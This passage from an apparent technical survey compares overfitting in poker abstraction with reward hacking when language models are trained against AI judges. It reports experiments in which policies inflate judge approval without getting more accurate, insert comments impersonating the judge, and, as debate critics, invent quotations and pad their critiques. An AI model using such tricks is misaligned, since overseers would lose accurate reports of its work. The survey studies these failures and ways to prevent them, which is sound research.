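An *abstraction* reduces this number by sorting hands into groups, called buckets, by how likely they are to win. A player in the *abstract game* sees only the bucket, so must treat all the hands in it alike. With ten buckets per round, about 57 million situations remain. In no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, programmers also restrict the bet sizes. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) describes the procedure as abstraction, solving and translation. In translation, the program looks up the bucket for its real hand and plays what the abstract solution prescribes.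 *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recounts that Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that play no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level, also relied on abstraction.

The usual way to solve the abstract game is *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a form of self-play. At every decision, CFR adds up how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy, and uses these totals to choose the next strategy. The average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium of the abstract game, for the same reason that the average policy approaches one in a preference game.

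### Calculating exploitability in the full game

In poker, exploitability is the average amount the best opponent wins per game when the players take turns in each position. To find that opponent, a program works backwards from the end of the game and picks the action that earns the most with each possible hand. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so a program that examined three billion per second would take about ten years to examine them all.

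Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to 76 days on one processor, or about a day on 72. Their program steps through the possible sequences of bets and public cards, which both players can see. At each point it calculates how likely the strategy under test is to hold each hand, then reuses these probabilities for all of the opponent's possible hands, up to 1,326. The result is exact, unlike the lower bound that a trained opponent gives.

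Exploitability and losses here are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A program that always folds loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Seven programs from a 2010 competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422. Their exploitability was hard to predict from their results against each other. One program lost 9 per game to the top-ranked entrant but was exploitable for 399, while another lost 3 to the same entrant and was exploitable for 135.

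Researchers still judge abstractions this way when they can. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model propose the features for sorting hands, then tested the resulting strategies against an exact best response in the unabstracted game.

### A finer abstraction can give a worse strategy

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested programmers' long-held assumption that a more detailed abstract game would give a less exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to solve exactly. Its deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a public card is dealt between two rounds of betting.

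The table shows how exploitable the first player's strategy was in full Leduc hold'em, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. When the public card appears, players with a restricted view learn only whether they have a pair.

| Player's view of its private card | Opponent's view in the solved game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| king or not | king or not | 272.2 |
| jack, queen or king | jack, queen or king | 359.9 |
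| unrestricted | jack, queen or king | 491.0 |
| nothing until the public card | unrestricted | 219.3 |

Giving both players a finer view made the strategy about a third more exploitable. Removing every restriction on the player, but not on its opponent, made the strategy even more exploitable. The player that at first could not see its own card had the least exploitable strategy of the four, because its opponent in the abstract game had no restrictions.

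The choice of bets had similar effects in a no-limit version. When players could only bet everything they had, the strategy's exploitability was 238.0. Allowing both players a bet equal to the pot raised this to 373.3, but adding two more bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

An abstract game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have picked a bad one. Waugh and colleagues therefore calculated the least exploitable equilibrium for some of the abstractions. For the abstraction in the second row of the table, even that equilibrium was exploitable for 357.7 in the real game. The choice of equilibrium can still make a large difference. In another case, one equilibrium was exploitable for 345.7 in the real game and another for 232.9, although neither was exploitable in the abstract game.

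A small game from the same paper shows how more options can hurt. The entries are the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstract game allows the row player only B and the opponent only c. The row player wins 5, and B never wins less than that in the full game. If the abstract game also allows A, the row player switches to A because it wins 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent can answer A with d, and the row player then wins nothing. The row player has learned to exploit a restriction on its opponent that exists only in the abstract game.

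The loss can be arbitrarily large. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, consider a game in which the row player chooses U or D and the abstraction leaves out one of the opponent's three options. The only solution of the abstract game plays U one third of the time. Against the missing option, D loses 1 and U loses 3k + 1, where k can be any positive number. The abstract solution therefore loses k + 1 on average, while always playing D never loses more than 1. The abstract solution's exploitability is zero in the abstract game and k in the full game. This parallels the earlier proof that a proxy gap of zero sets no useful limit on the true gap.

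Such cases seem to be uncommon in limit hold'em. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues tried four ways of sorting hands, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010 as their abstractions grew.

### Solving the abstract game too well

Improving the *solution* to a fixed abstract game was less reliable. As CFR ran, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game used for training, but in full hold'em it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues call this a form of overfitting.

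*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports results for two abstractions of almost the same size. With ten buckets per round, full-game exploitability fell to 277 after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. With 9,000 buckets and a player that forgets its earlier buckets, it fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289. In both cases, a programmer who measured progress only in the abstract game would have continued past the low point.

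Ganzfried and colleagues suspected that the exact probabilities in an abstract solution were too finely tuned to the abstraction, so they tried removing every action that a strategy chose less than 15% of the time. This reduced the exploitability of their own program, GS6, from 463.6 to 318.5, even though the new strategy was no longer an equilibrium of the abstract game. The same change raised the exploitability of the University of Alberta's program from 235.2 to 258.5. Only a test in the full game showed which program the change would help.

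Stopping CFR early has the same drawback, because choosing when to stop requires measuring exploitability in the full game. It also leaves most of the problem unsolved, since the ten-bucket abstraction contained strategies far less exploitable than 277 and CFR did not find them.

### Letting the opponent play the real game

Johanson, Bard and colleagues found such strategies with a method called CFR-BR, where BR stands for best response. The learner still sees only buckets and still updates its strategy with CFR. Its opponent sees its own exact cards instead of a bucket, though not the learner's cards, and plays a best response in the full game. Training therefore approaches the solution of

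max over strategies in the abstraction of (min over all opponents in the full game of the learner's winnings)

This is the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can express. Waugh and colleagues had already proved that refining the abstraction in this setting never makes that strategy more exploitable, because the learner gains strategies to choose from while the set of opponents stays the same. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability against an unrestricted opponent fell from 219.3 to 69.0 and then 55.2 as the player's abstraction became finer. Overfitting to the abstract game also disappears, because training now reduces full-game exploitability directly.

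Waugh and colleagues thought this was impractical for large games. Running CFR with an unrestricted opponent in limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory, and calculating a complete best response would take 76 processor-days per round. CFR-BR instead samples some of the public cards in each round and calculates the best response only for the part of the game that follows them. The opponent uses CFR for its earlier decisions and requires about one gigabyte of memory.

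The gains were large:

| Abstraction of limit hold'em | CFR, final strategy | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier buckets forgotten | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| 2011 competition program, about 100 times larger | 104.4 | 41.2 |

CFR-BR did better in each of the small abstractions than CFR did in the largest, so changing the opponent helped more than making the abstraction a hundred times larger. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) repeated the comparison in twelve abstractions. CFR's strategies were exploitable for 282 to 358, and CFR-BR's for 65 to 106.

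The safer CFR-BR strategies nevertheless lost to the more exploitable CFR strategies in direct play, by about 17 to 26 per game in the two smaller abstractions. CFR's strategy is close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no strategy within that abstraction can beat it by much. CFR-BR gives up some winnings against opponents within the abstraction to limit its losses to opponents outside it. A programmer who kept the winner of these matches would have kept the strategy that was three to five times as exploitable.

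### Where the comparison with a judge breaks down

In limit hold'em, abstraction restricts what the players can do but doesn't change the payoffs, so two strategies from the same abstraction get the same average result against each other in the abstract game as in real poker. Exploitability measured in the abstract game can therefore be too low, because it leaves out some opponents, but never too high. In a preference game, however, the judge can be wrong in either direction about any pair of responses, including when it compares a trained policy's responses with those of the policy it started from.

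Because of this difference, an overfitted poker strategy does not count as hacking in the sense used for preference games, which requires losing to the base policy under P*. The final CFR strategy is more exploitable than an earlier one from the same run, but it would lose almost nothing to that earlier strategy in real poker. The poker results are good evidence that the two gaps can move in opposite directions during training, but not that a policy can end up worse than the one it started from, as "always H" did in the example with the hack.

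The errors also have different causes. In poker, they come from programmers grouping hands that they expect to play alike, and the rules still award the chips correctly. A judge can be badly wrong about a rare response, and training can then make that response common. In the two hold'em runs, overfitting raised exploitability by only 10% to 20% from its lowest point, but there is no reason to expect a similar limit on the damage from hacking a judge.

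CFR-BR is also much harder to imitate with a judge. The rules of poker are known exactly, so a computer can score as many hands as processing time allows. With enough computing, programmers could even do without the abstraction. Johanson reports that he and his colleagues essentially solved limit hold'em this way, using 900 processor-years. If P* is human preference, people would have to compare the responses of an opponent scored by P* with the learner's throughout training, and nobody could search all possible responses for the best one. The method of Ye and colleagues comes closest because it collects new comparisons as the policy changes, but it has to estimate P* from a limited number of labels.

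## Language models trained against a judge

Researchers can't repeat the poker calculation for a language model, but on tasks with checkable answers they can track throughout training how often the judge approves of the policy's answers and how often those answers are correct. Most of the evidence of hacking so far, such as Nash-EMA's long, list-filled answers and the falling benchmark scores in the *RSPO* experiments, uses a second language model as the standard. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one, by contrast, is not affected by style.

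### Approval rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The judge accepts or rejects each answer separately and no two policies compete, so this is not a preference game, although Zhou calls it self-play. Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode and required a short fixed format, which kept accuracy low and produced many wrong answers that the judge could approve.

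The table shows results on 1,319 test questions. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last row is from the run with the smallest effect.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

With five rounds instead of two, the judge still accepted about 90% of answers and accuracy still did not improve.

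A control run used the same algorithm and questions but rewarded answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation, not DPO. Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions, and it accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after. The number of wrong answers had barely changed, so training had made the errors more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, so a simple preference for longer answers cannot explain the increase.

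We can turn this judge into a preference by saying that an accepted answer beats a rejected one and every other pair ties. If the judge accepts a policy's answers with probability p, the strongest conceivable opponent gives only accepted answers. It wins when the judge rejects the policy's answer and ties otherwise, so its win rate is ½ + ½(1 − p), and the proxy gap is at most 1 − p. Training reduced this upper bound from 0.28 to 0.06. If correct answers beat wrong ones in the same way, the true gap is 1 minus the accuracy, which was 0.79 before training and 0.80 after it.

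The trained policy beats the original 61% of the time under the judge's preference and 49.7% of the time under the true preference. The policy gained a lot of approval from the judge without getting better, but 49.7% is too close to one half to show that it got worse, so it barely meets the working definition of hacking. Zhou does not calculate any of these quantities. This is also only the simplest kind of preference game, because a preference built from two grades of answer cannot contain cycles.

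### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou gave the same answers to the Llama and Gemma judges mentioned earlier and to a larger Qwen model:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures again come from the run with the smallest effect, in which the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training. If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 497. Across three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers on average after training.

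Rewarding the policy for satisfying the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Any voting rule that combines such judges is also more likely to accept that answer, so a policy can satisfy all the judges by making its errors look more plausible.

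### Runs with little or no inflation

Zhou's main measure is the *judge–truth gap*, the judge's acceptance rate minus the accuracy. It is not a duality gap, since it involves no opponent. The judge–truth gap equals the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected, so it cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from arithmetic, because an acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. Data can contradict only the version that uses the accuracy *before* training, which fails if training makes the policy much less accurate. The bound is still useful for seeing where a judge could do the most damage:

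| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, 4B model | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, 8B model | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems), with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

High accuracy limits the average damage but does not make the judge reliable. In the third row, there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them after training.

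Training did not always raise the judge's acceptance rate, even when accuracy was low. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the acceptance rate fell slightly, to 60% and 64%. A short training run may not produce the errors that the judge is most likely to accept. Even in those two runs, the judge accepted more than twice as many answers as were correct, as it had before training. A stricter judge also left less to exploit. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its acceptance rate rose less during training.

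### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject an answer when unsure, did not fix this. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The fix was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and to count the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

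A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can be at most its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The actual false acceptance rate was 71.9%, which suggests that the judge was not solving the problems independently, despite its instructions.

Zhou then used a stricter form as the training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy in math stayed about the same.

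The experiment's design accounts for part of the improvement. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%, so the judge could grade the policy's answers against its own solutions, which were usually correct. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems first also had 2,048 tokens to reason with, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so part of its advantage may come from reasoning for longer.

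The repair can widen the judge–truth gap when the judge is weak. In a test on programming problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it judged best. This selection raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, because the judge approved of nearly everything it selected, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap further, to 0.64, since most of its solutions were wrong. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the same change reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match, so it does not yet apply to essays or advice.

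### A strong policy and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a judge weaker than the policy, as might happen if developers used an older model to train its successor. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

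The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes was the policy's reward. Kenton and colleagues tracked this reward, the policy's accuracy, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. During training, the reward kept rising while the correlation fell steadily. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

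A flawed judge can therefore produce real improvement at first. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of training on a judge's reward raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder math problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on an answer key raised it to 76.9%. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such a gain might disappear if training continued much longer. A developer could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but would need the correct answers to find it.

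The policy often used crude tricks, such as adding comments to its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tricks also worked on new problems. The difference in reward between training and held-out problems was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may apply to almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. A high reward on held-out problems is therefore no evidence against hacking if the same judge assigns the reward.

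### Comparing two answers did not help

Kenton and colleagues also tried a reward much closer to a preference game. They showed the judge two of the policy's solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the solution it chose and 0 to the other. Each solution was rewarded for beating another from the current policy, as in self-play. The policy hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, although the researchers had expected that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one.

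Many of these comparisons have no correct winner. At 70% accuracy, two independent solutions are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so 58% of pairs do not differ in correctness. The real share is probably higher, because both attempts tend to fail on hard problems. The judge has to choose a winner anyway, and may choose by style, as in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues.

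This was a preliminary experiment. Kenton and colleagues held out no problems from training, and compared the policy with a baseline trained the same way with the same number of judgments. They did not study in detail what the policy had learned. The result counts against the idea that pairwise comparison prevents hacking, but it is weak evidence that comparison generally makes hacking faster.

A few other studies have used rewards of this kind. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), each answer's reward was its average win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. This average estimates P̂(y ≻ π), the quantity in the self-play update. The training judges learned from labels produced by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. P̂ and P* are therefore separate, but P* is again defined by a language model.

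In image generation, comparisons did reduce hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a policy whose images drifted toward a dark style when it was trained to maximize a reward model's scores. Converting the same scores into win rates, by comparing every pair of images in a group, greatly reduced the drift. The conversion changed how strongly training favored each image, but the image with the highest score in a group still had the highest win rate. This may slow a hack without removing the incentive for it.

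*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason comparisons might work better than scores. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divides differences in score by the spread of scores within each group, so a small spread magnifies random noise. Comparisons may be less noisy, but they don't remove consistent bias. The paper's tasks, such as travel planning, have no answer key, so its experiments can't show whether comparisons make the judge more accurate or only more consistent.

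Developers can also correct for biases they know about. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. They also multiply each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half its original reward. These corrections would not have stopped the impersonation that Kenton and colleagues observed, because nobody had anticipated it.

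### A critic can hack the judge too

The debate in Kenton and colleagues' paper is a different constant-sum game. Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes on whether Alice's answer is correct. If Alice receives a reward of r, Bob receives 1 − r. The same model plays both roles during training, but developers use only Alice's first answer afterwards. Since the roles differ, neither player can copy the other, and the value of the game need not be one half.

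Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% with the judge alone to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. Debate's more useful effect was to keep accuracy near its peak and the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer.

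Slower training may explain part of this, since the learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Another experiment gives better evidence that debate itself helps. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts remained most reliable when Alice could also rebut the critique, less so with the critique alone, and least with no debate. A lower learning rate would not obviously explain why the rebuttal helped.

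All of these results depended on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same research, adds that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

A constant-sum game does not protect the judge, because the two rewards add up to one whatever the judge decides, and each player gains by misleading the judge in its own favor. The opponent helps protect the judge only if true objections are more persuasive than false ones. When objections could be any length, long ones did better than true ones.

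Bob still used some tricks within the word limit, such as writing in bold and capital letters and complaining about ambiguous wording in the problem. With the weakened judge, he also invented quotations from Alice's solution. In one version of the prompt, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because confirming them earned him no reward. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A word limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

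The judge seems to be part of the difficulty. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

Kenton and colleagues report that solutions also became more accurate in a similar debate experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic in that experiment increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, most of which the policy could already solve.

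The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several attempts instead of training the models. Longer debates resisted hacking better, but optimizing both players worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing only the solver against a fixed critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The results could differ because selection puts less pressure on a critic than a long training run does.

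In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied prover–estimator games, a form of debate in which one model argues for claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The game's equilibrium is supposed to reward honest play, but the trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Training did not reach the good equilibrium in these experiments, unlike in the example with A, B and H, where training reached an equilibrium that was itself bad.

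### Nobody has yet measured both quantities

Neither Zhou nor Kenton and colleagues measured a duality gap. Kenton and colleagues came closest, with matches between each version of Alice and versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Later versions of Alice generally won more often until about 40% of the way through training, and then the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. But the versions of Bob had not been trained to beat the particular Alice they faced, and the judge decided every match.

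No study from 2026 appears to report both a measured duality gap and a measure of hacking for a language model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* counts how often its group of preference models makes the opposite choice from a language model that stands in for people. This happened on 34.3% of pairs from the untrained policies and 19.4% of pairs from policies trained to compete over the group's disagreement. The paper doesn't report a duality gap for either set of policies.

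Hosseini and colleagues come closer, because Best-of-Nash produces a policy with a proxy gap of zero within each sample of responses. On a summarization task, increasing the sample from 1 response to 64 raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, as judged by a separate language model. The results showed no sign of hacking, but the method limits how far a rare hack can spread. A response that the reference policy gives one time in 1,000 appears in only about 6% of samples of 64, so Best-of-Nash cannot give it more often than that. In Zhou's programming test, where selection did inflate the judge's approval, wrong programs that the judge liked were already common.

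Kenton and colleagues' pairwise experiment could be extended to measure both the policy's proxy gap and its accuracy. Researchers would save the policy at several points in training, train a new opponent against each saved version to estimate its proxy gap, and use the answer key to measure its accuracy. If the opponents found less and less to exploit while accuracy fell, the experiment would reproduce in a language model what the poker researchers saw when they ran CFR for too long.

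## Putting doubt about the judge into the game

Most of the methods described so far treat the judge's preference P̂ as fixed, although developers know that it is partly wrong. Some researchers build that doubt into the game. They replace P̂ with a set S of preferences, any of which might be the true one, and let an adversary choose both the opposing policy and the preference that scores the match. The policy then solves

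max over π of [min over π′ and over P in S of P(π ≻ π′)]

Let V be the worst-case win rate that the resulting policy achieves. If P* belongs to S, the adversary could have chosen it, so the policy wins at least a fraction V of its comparisons under P* against every opponent. The true gap is then at most 1 − 2V. The base policy is one of those opponents, so V also limits hacking. With V = 0.45, the true gap is at most 0.1, and the policy loses to its base at most 55% of the time under P*.

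V cannot exceed one half, because the opponent can always copy the policy. It is often much lower, since a larger set gives the adversary more to choose from. If S contains P*, the true gap could still be as large as 0.8 when V = 0.1. Otherwise, V sets no limit on the true gap. Developers therefore need a set large enough to contain P* but small enough to keep V close to one half.

Some objectives are cautious but don't account for the possibility that the judge is wrong. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces a response's average win rate with a measure that gives extra weight to its worst results across opponents, annotators or prompts. This can protect annotators with minority preferences, but the judge's preferences stay fixed. In the example with a good answer A, a mediocre answer B and a hack H, the judge prefers H to both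 A and B 90% of the time, so a player that is averse to uneven results has no reason to avoid H.

### Pessimism can favor responses that nobody has compared

A natural choice for S is the set of preferences that fit the training comparisons about as well as the judge does. Ye and colleagues used such a set in their algorithm for a fixed dataset. Researchers call this approach *pessimism* because it evaluates the policy under the worst case consistent with the data.

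Gupta and colleagues use three responses to show how pessimism can go wrong. In the data, y₁ always beats y₂, and y₃ is never compared with anything. S therefore allows any outcome for y₃, from winning every comparison to losing every one. Without a KL penalty, a pessimistic policy gives y₃ half the time, although one might expect it to avoid y₃.

The adversary has two strong attacks:

- It can always give y₃ and choose a preference under which y₃ beats the other two. The policy then gets only a tie, and only when it also gives y₃, so its win rate is π(y₃)/2.
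- It can always give y₁ and choose a preference under which y₁ beats y₃. The policy's win rate is then π(y₁)/2.

Since π(y₁) and π(y₃) add up to at most 1, the smaller of these win rates is at most 25%. The policy reaches 25% by choosing y₁ and y₃ half the time each. The seemingly sensible policy of always choosing y₁ has a worst-case win rate of zero because the first attack beats it every time.

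If people in fact always prefer y₁ to y₃, "always y₁" beats the pessimistic policy in 75% of comparisons. The problem grows with the number of unseen responses. With 99 of them, by the same argument, the policy gives y₁ and each unseen response 1% of the time, and "always y₁" beats it in 99.5% of comparisons. For a language model, almost every possible response is missing from the data.

Pessimism about rewards has the opposite effect. The learner gives each response the lowest score the data allow, so unseen responses score badly and the policy avoids them. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), such a learner stays within its data and can compete with any policy the data cover well. With preferences, the adversary can assume that y₃ loses when the policy gives it and wins when the opponent gives it, so avoiding y₃ does not make the policy safe.

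Plain pessimism does work if the data have *unilateral coverage*, meaning that they determine how the Nash policy performs against every possible opponent. But pessimism may be unnecessary in that case. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) fit one preference to the data by least squares and solve the KL-penalized game for it. If the class of candidate preferences contains the true one, their bound on the true penalized gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while the earlier pessimistic bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both bounds require unilateral coverage, which the data in the example with y₃ lack.

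### An opponent limited to familiar responses

Gupta and colleagues fix the objective by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. In the example, the opponent may give only y₁ and y₂. "Always y₁" then wins at least half the time whatever the adversary assumes about y₃, so it becomes the pessimistic policy.

For larger problems, they define a set of *covered* policies using a constant C, which is at least 1. Take any two covered policies and any two preferences in S. The average squared disagreement between the two preferences, on responses from the two policies, must be at most C times the average on pairs from the data. A policy qualifies if it never gives any response more than √C times as often as the policy that generated the data. If S contains P*, the trained policy π satisfies

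P*(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered opponent π′. Here ε is the most that any two preferences in S can disagree, on average, about pairs from the data.

The policy that would solve the restricted game if P* were known wins at least half the time under P* against every covered opponent. In the pessimistic game, the adversary may score this policy with another preference in S, but on covered responses this lowers its win rate by at most √(Cε). The trained policy has the best worst case of all policies, so its worst case is at least as good as this policy's. The published bound has an extra factor of 2 because its proof uses a looser inequality than necessary.

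With C = 1 and ε = 0.0025, the policy is guaranteed to win at least 40% of comparisons with any covered opponent. If C is 100, which lets opponents give a response up to ten times as often as it appears in the data, the same ε gives a bound below zero. Restoring the 40% guarantee would require an ε of 0.000025.

The data always covers the policy that generated it. If that policy is also the base policy, the bound limits how badly the trained policy can lose to it. The bound doesn't apply to opponents that use responses the data doesn't cover, so the true gap may still be large. Like the earlier theorems about P*, the bound applies only to the preference that generated the labels.

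### Training the judge against the policy

Searching S exactly is impractical for a language model. Gupta and colleagues approximate the search with an algorithm called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), in which the preference model changes during training. It starts as the ordinary judge, and each round has three steps:

1. The policy takes a small step to raise its win rate, according to the current preference model, against a slow-moving average of its own past versions.
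2. The preference model takes a small step to lower that win rate. It pays a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original judge's verdicts on pairs like those in the data.
3. The moving average shifts slightly towards the new policy.

A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model. The penalty applies only to pairs like those in the data, so the adversary is penalized less for changing the judge's verdicts on other pairs, where the judge has the least evidence.

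The guarantee does not apply to P3O because one of its approximations replaces the objective with an upper bound, and raising an upper bound need not raise the objective. The algorithm can pull the opponent towards the policy that generated the data, but Gupta and colleagues switched this off for language models because that policy was similar to the reference policy. Their experiments therefore mostly test an adversarial judge rather than a restricted opponent.

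They tested the restriction itself in games with three responses, where they could search all policies and preferences on a grid. Each dataset had 500 comparisons, and one response appeared rarely or never. When people disliked the rare response, the restricted objective kept the policy from giving it too often. When the rare response was good, a learner without pessimism could do better, because a few comparisons were enough to show that the response was good.

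On a summarization task, a policy with 770 million parameters learned from a judge with 3 billion. According to the original judge, every method kept improving and REINFORCE did better than P3O and PRPO, but Gemini 1.5 Flash rated P3O and PRPO higher. With a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE's win rate against the reference policy stayed near 100% according to its own reward model, while Gemini's ratings of it steadily fell. P3O did not decline over 20,000 steps, although its penalty was even weaker. Its summaries settled at about the average length of the human-preferred summaries in the data.

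That comparison somewhat favors P3O, because the evaluation prompt described Gemini as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini's ratings to choose each method's settings, including λ. They therefore based the amount of doubt to allow on the evaluator's ratings rather than on an estimate of the judge's error.

The helpfulness task used policies and judges with 8 billion parameters. On this task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA gave the long, list-filled answers mentioned earlier. In one sample conversation, the user asks about large lakes and then says thank you. The P3O model replies that the user is welcome, while the Nash-EMA model writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea.

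Gemini still preferred Nash-EMA's answers until the researchers also asked it to favor conciseness. Gemini and the judge were both biased toward longer answers, and the researchers could correct for this in Gemini because they knew about the bias and could describe it in a prompt. If the two models had shared a less familiar bias, the researchers would probably have accepted the first evaluation.

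### A fixed radius around the judge

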